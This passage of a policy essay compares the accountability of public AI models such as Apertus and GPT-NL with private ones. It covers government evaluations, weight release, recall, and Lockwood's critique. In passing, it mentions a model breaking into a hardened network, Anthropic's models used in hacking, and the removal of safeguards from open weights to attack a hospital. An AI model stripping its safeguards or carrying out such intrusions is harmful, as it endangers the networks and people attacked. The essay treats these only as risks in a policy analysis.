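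Political interest in the topic does not make CAISI's measurements wrong. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 included results favorable to the Chinese company. V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitive American model in the cost comparison, on five of seven tests, with differences ranging from 53 percent less expensive to 41 percent more. A unit that only wanted to flatter American companies could have left out these results. NIST also reported that V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, about eight months behind the leading American models.

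Outsiders can check part of this. The capability comparison used nine tests. CAISI describes two of them as held out, meaning that developers could not have trained on the questions, and it built one of those two, PortBench, itself. Outsiders have to trust CAISI about both. The other seven are easier to repeat, and outsiders can do so because DeepSeek publishes its model weights. Publishing weights therefore protects a developer against a biased evaluator, as well as protecting the public against the developer.

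An evaluation is somewhat more credible when a second government takes part. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model performed significantly below the latest leading models on preliminary tests of hacking skill. The British institute has no duty to promote American technology, but Britain is a US ally, so a country with closer ties to China would have been a more convincing partner.

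CAISI also faces political pressure. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that the White House had reined in CAISI. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, wrote to the Commerce Department about CAISI in August. None of this shows that anyone altered a result, but it does show a problem that supporters of public AI tend to overlook. An agency that answers to elected politicians is accountable in the sense those supporters want, but the politicians may favour a particular developer.

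Koth (2025), in *There is a Model for That*, looks to the institutions of science for a solution. He warns that state programmes can turn into "AI nationalism", in which governments treat AI as an asset to defend against other countries. Scientific norms instead favour shared results and organised scepticism, the habit of testing every claim regardless of who makes it. Universities seem better placed than ministries to publish awkward findings, but EPFL helped to evaluate its own model, so the scepticism has to come from a different university.

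### Models of different danger

Public models are less capable than the strongest private ones, so comparing the openness of Apertus with that of GPT-6.2 Astra also means comparing a fairly harmless model with a dangerous one. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and the UK institute watched it break into a hardened network. If OpenAI published the weights, anyone with enough hardware could remove the safeguards and try to break into a hospital's network. The Swiss team did not have to weigh that risk to the same degree, and neither does the GPT-NL team, which says it is not competing with the biggest models.

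Danger is a good reason to withhold the weights of the strongest models, but it doesn't justify withholding much else. A company could tell website owners which edition of a web archive it used, and publish the settings it used in its tests, without helping anyone learn to hack. A fairer comparison would be between Apertus and companies' smaller or older models, because developers can't use danger to justify publishing nothing for those models.

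The excuse may also stop distinguishing private developers from public ones. If NIST's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 is roughly right, much of what the leading closed models can do today may be downloadable within a year. Sieker and colleagues want at least one fully open model whose abilities approach those of the best proprietary systems. A public laboratory that built one would face the same choice as OpenAI and might well decide the same way.

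### Weights that nobody can recall

Suppose an evaluator finds, six months after a model's release, that a certain phrase makes it output real people's home addresses. The developer's options then depend on how it released the model.

| Release | What the developer can do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, like GPT-6.2 Astra | Block the phrase or withdraw the model for everyone at once | Outsiders can't see whether it removed the cause |
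| Controlled licence, like GPT-NL | Write to every licensed user | Users may not install the new version |
| Fully open, like Apertus | Publish a warning, a filter or a corrected version | Nobody knows where all the copies are |

TNO gives this as a reason for its licence, which lets it identify the model's users and tell them about changes. The licence does not make correction easy. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that publishers can withdraw their text, but that TNO can't feasibly retrain the model each time one does. A publisher that withdraws keeps receiving its share until the next version is released, and the old version still contains whatever it learned from the publisher's text.

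Testing before release is worth more for an open model, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that outside testers would catch half of such flaws before release. If the flaw would do €50 million of damage over the life of an open model's copies, the testers save €500,000 on average (0.02 × 0.5 × €50 million). If a company could withdraw the model after €5 million of damage, the same testers save €50,000. These figures are invented, but testing is worth more for an open model whenever recall would limit the harm. Builders of open models therefore have a stronger reason to invite outside testers before release than companies that can withdraw theirs, though they have faced less public pressure to do so.

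The power to recall a model can also harm the people who rely on it. Open Future reports that when access to Anthropic's Fable model abruptly ended in June 2026, the Dutch worried about how much they depended on American AI. A hospital that runs its own copy of Apertus cannot lose access this way.

### Lockwood's criticism

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood goes line by line through a 2024 paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator that proposed that the American government build its own AI, from computing infrastructure to models. He calls his notes loose and admits that he is no policy expert, but he worked as a contractor in government supercomputing before he joined the AI infrastructure business, so he knows how both kinds of employer work.

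His biggest complaint is that the government can't simply decide to hire leading AI engineers, because it would have to pay them more than the president earns, and the good ones dislike slow institutions. He writes that competing with the largest companies to build frontier models for safety research is "not tractable". When Congress fails to pass a budget, a public data centre might sit idle for weeks, which no private owner would tolerate.

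Lockwood also denies that companies are unaccountable. He says a company's share price generally falls when it does something bad for society, and that employees who thought their firms careless about safety have left to found rivals with private money. He finds it absurd to think a government system would be free of conflicts of interest. The Vanderbilt paper partly agrees. It mentions the government's surveillance of civil rights leaders and calls for strict privacy rules and independent oversight of public AI. Lockwood wonders why only public AI should have them.

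Some of Lockwood's objections do not apply to the more modest proposals. Sieker and colleagues reject a publicly owned system that does everything itself, and would rather coordinate public, private and non-profit contributors. Building a useful public model is also cheaper than Lockwood suggests. About 25 people work on GPT-NL, and its research manager, Frank Brinkkemper, says in TNO's report that he does not recognise the idea that the Netherlands lacks the talent. But neither GPT-NL, judging by its test scores, nor Apertus is near the frontier, so Lockwood's objection still mostly holds against the hope of a public model that matches the best private ones.

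The best reply is that investors can punish a harm through the share price only if they hear about it, and they have a financial reason to do so only if it will cost the company money. The public learned of the hacking by Anthropic's models only because Anthropic disclosed it. Even when investors know about a harm to a small language community, it will lower the share price only by roughly what those customers are worth to the company. Investor pressure therefore works best after outsiders have examined the company, which is what the supporters of public AI were asking for. Competition doesn't solve this by itself, because rival firms can also keep their incidents private.

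CAISI's mandate shows that Lockwood is right about conflicts of interest in government. His question about privacy rules has an easy answer, which is to impose them on both public and private developers.

### The argument that survives

A defensible version has to drop the idea that private ownership is enough to make a developer unaccountable. It could say this instead:

1. Outsiders can judge a developer only by what they can inspect. That means open release or, where release would be dangerous, deep access for evaluators whom the developer does not choose.
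2. A private developer can refuse both unless a law compels it, and it often has commercial reasons to refuse.
3. A government that pays for a model can demand both before it pays, and freedom of information law may already cover the people who build it.
4. If the government makes those demands, and gives someone with no stake in the model the power to act on what evaluators find, its developers will be more accountable than a company that faces neither.

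In this version of the argument, private ownership is a reason to expect less accountability. But the Allen Institute shows that a private organisation can choose to be open, and a legislature can require others to be. The argument depends mostly on the "if" in its last step. The Dutch state could have made its €13.5 million conditional on research access to the weights from the day the first pilot began. To get the same access from OpenAI, it would need OpenAI's consent or a law.
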